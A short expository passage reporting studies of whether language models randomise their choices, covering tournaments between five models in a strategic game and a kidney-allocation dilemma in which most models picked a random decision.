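Yang ran ten tournaments for every pairing of five models. The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, mostly ignored the offered horses whatever the prompt said. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash used them more when the prompt stated that uniform random choice was the equilibrium. Against weaker opponents, these three models often dropped the random choices and exploited the opponents' patterns. Doing so is reasonable against a predictable opponent, but it makes the stronger model easier to predict too.

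A prompt that told the story behind the game and encouraged clever play could lead even strong models away from randomizing. In one case, o4-mini's output first suggested that random play was the equilibrium, but later included doubts about this and speculation that the best strategy was more complex. Yang measured randomization by how often a model took the offered horse, so an attempt to randomize in some other way would count as the model following its own strategy. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

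In other settings, models readily leave a decision to chance. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, which of two patients should receive a scarce kidney. One patient's behaviour had contributed to the illness, and the models could choose either patient or a random decision. Most models chose the random decision nearly every time, while 67.6 percent of human participants chose the patient without the harmful behaviour. Reasoning, if anything, made models more likely to favour chance. But "decide randomly" was one of the listed answers, so a model could give it in every run and leave the random draw to someone else.
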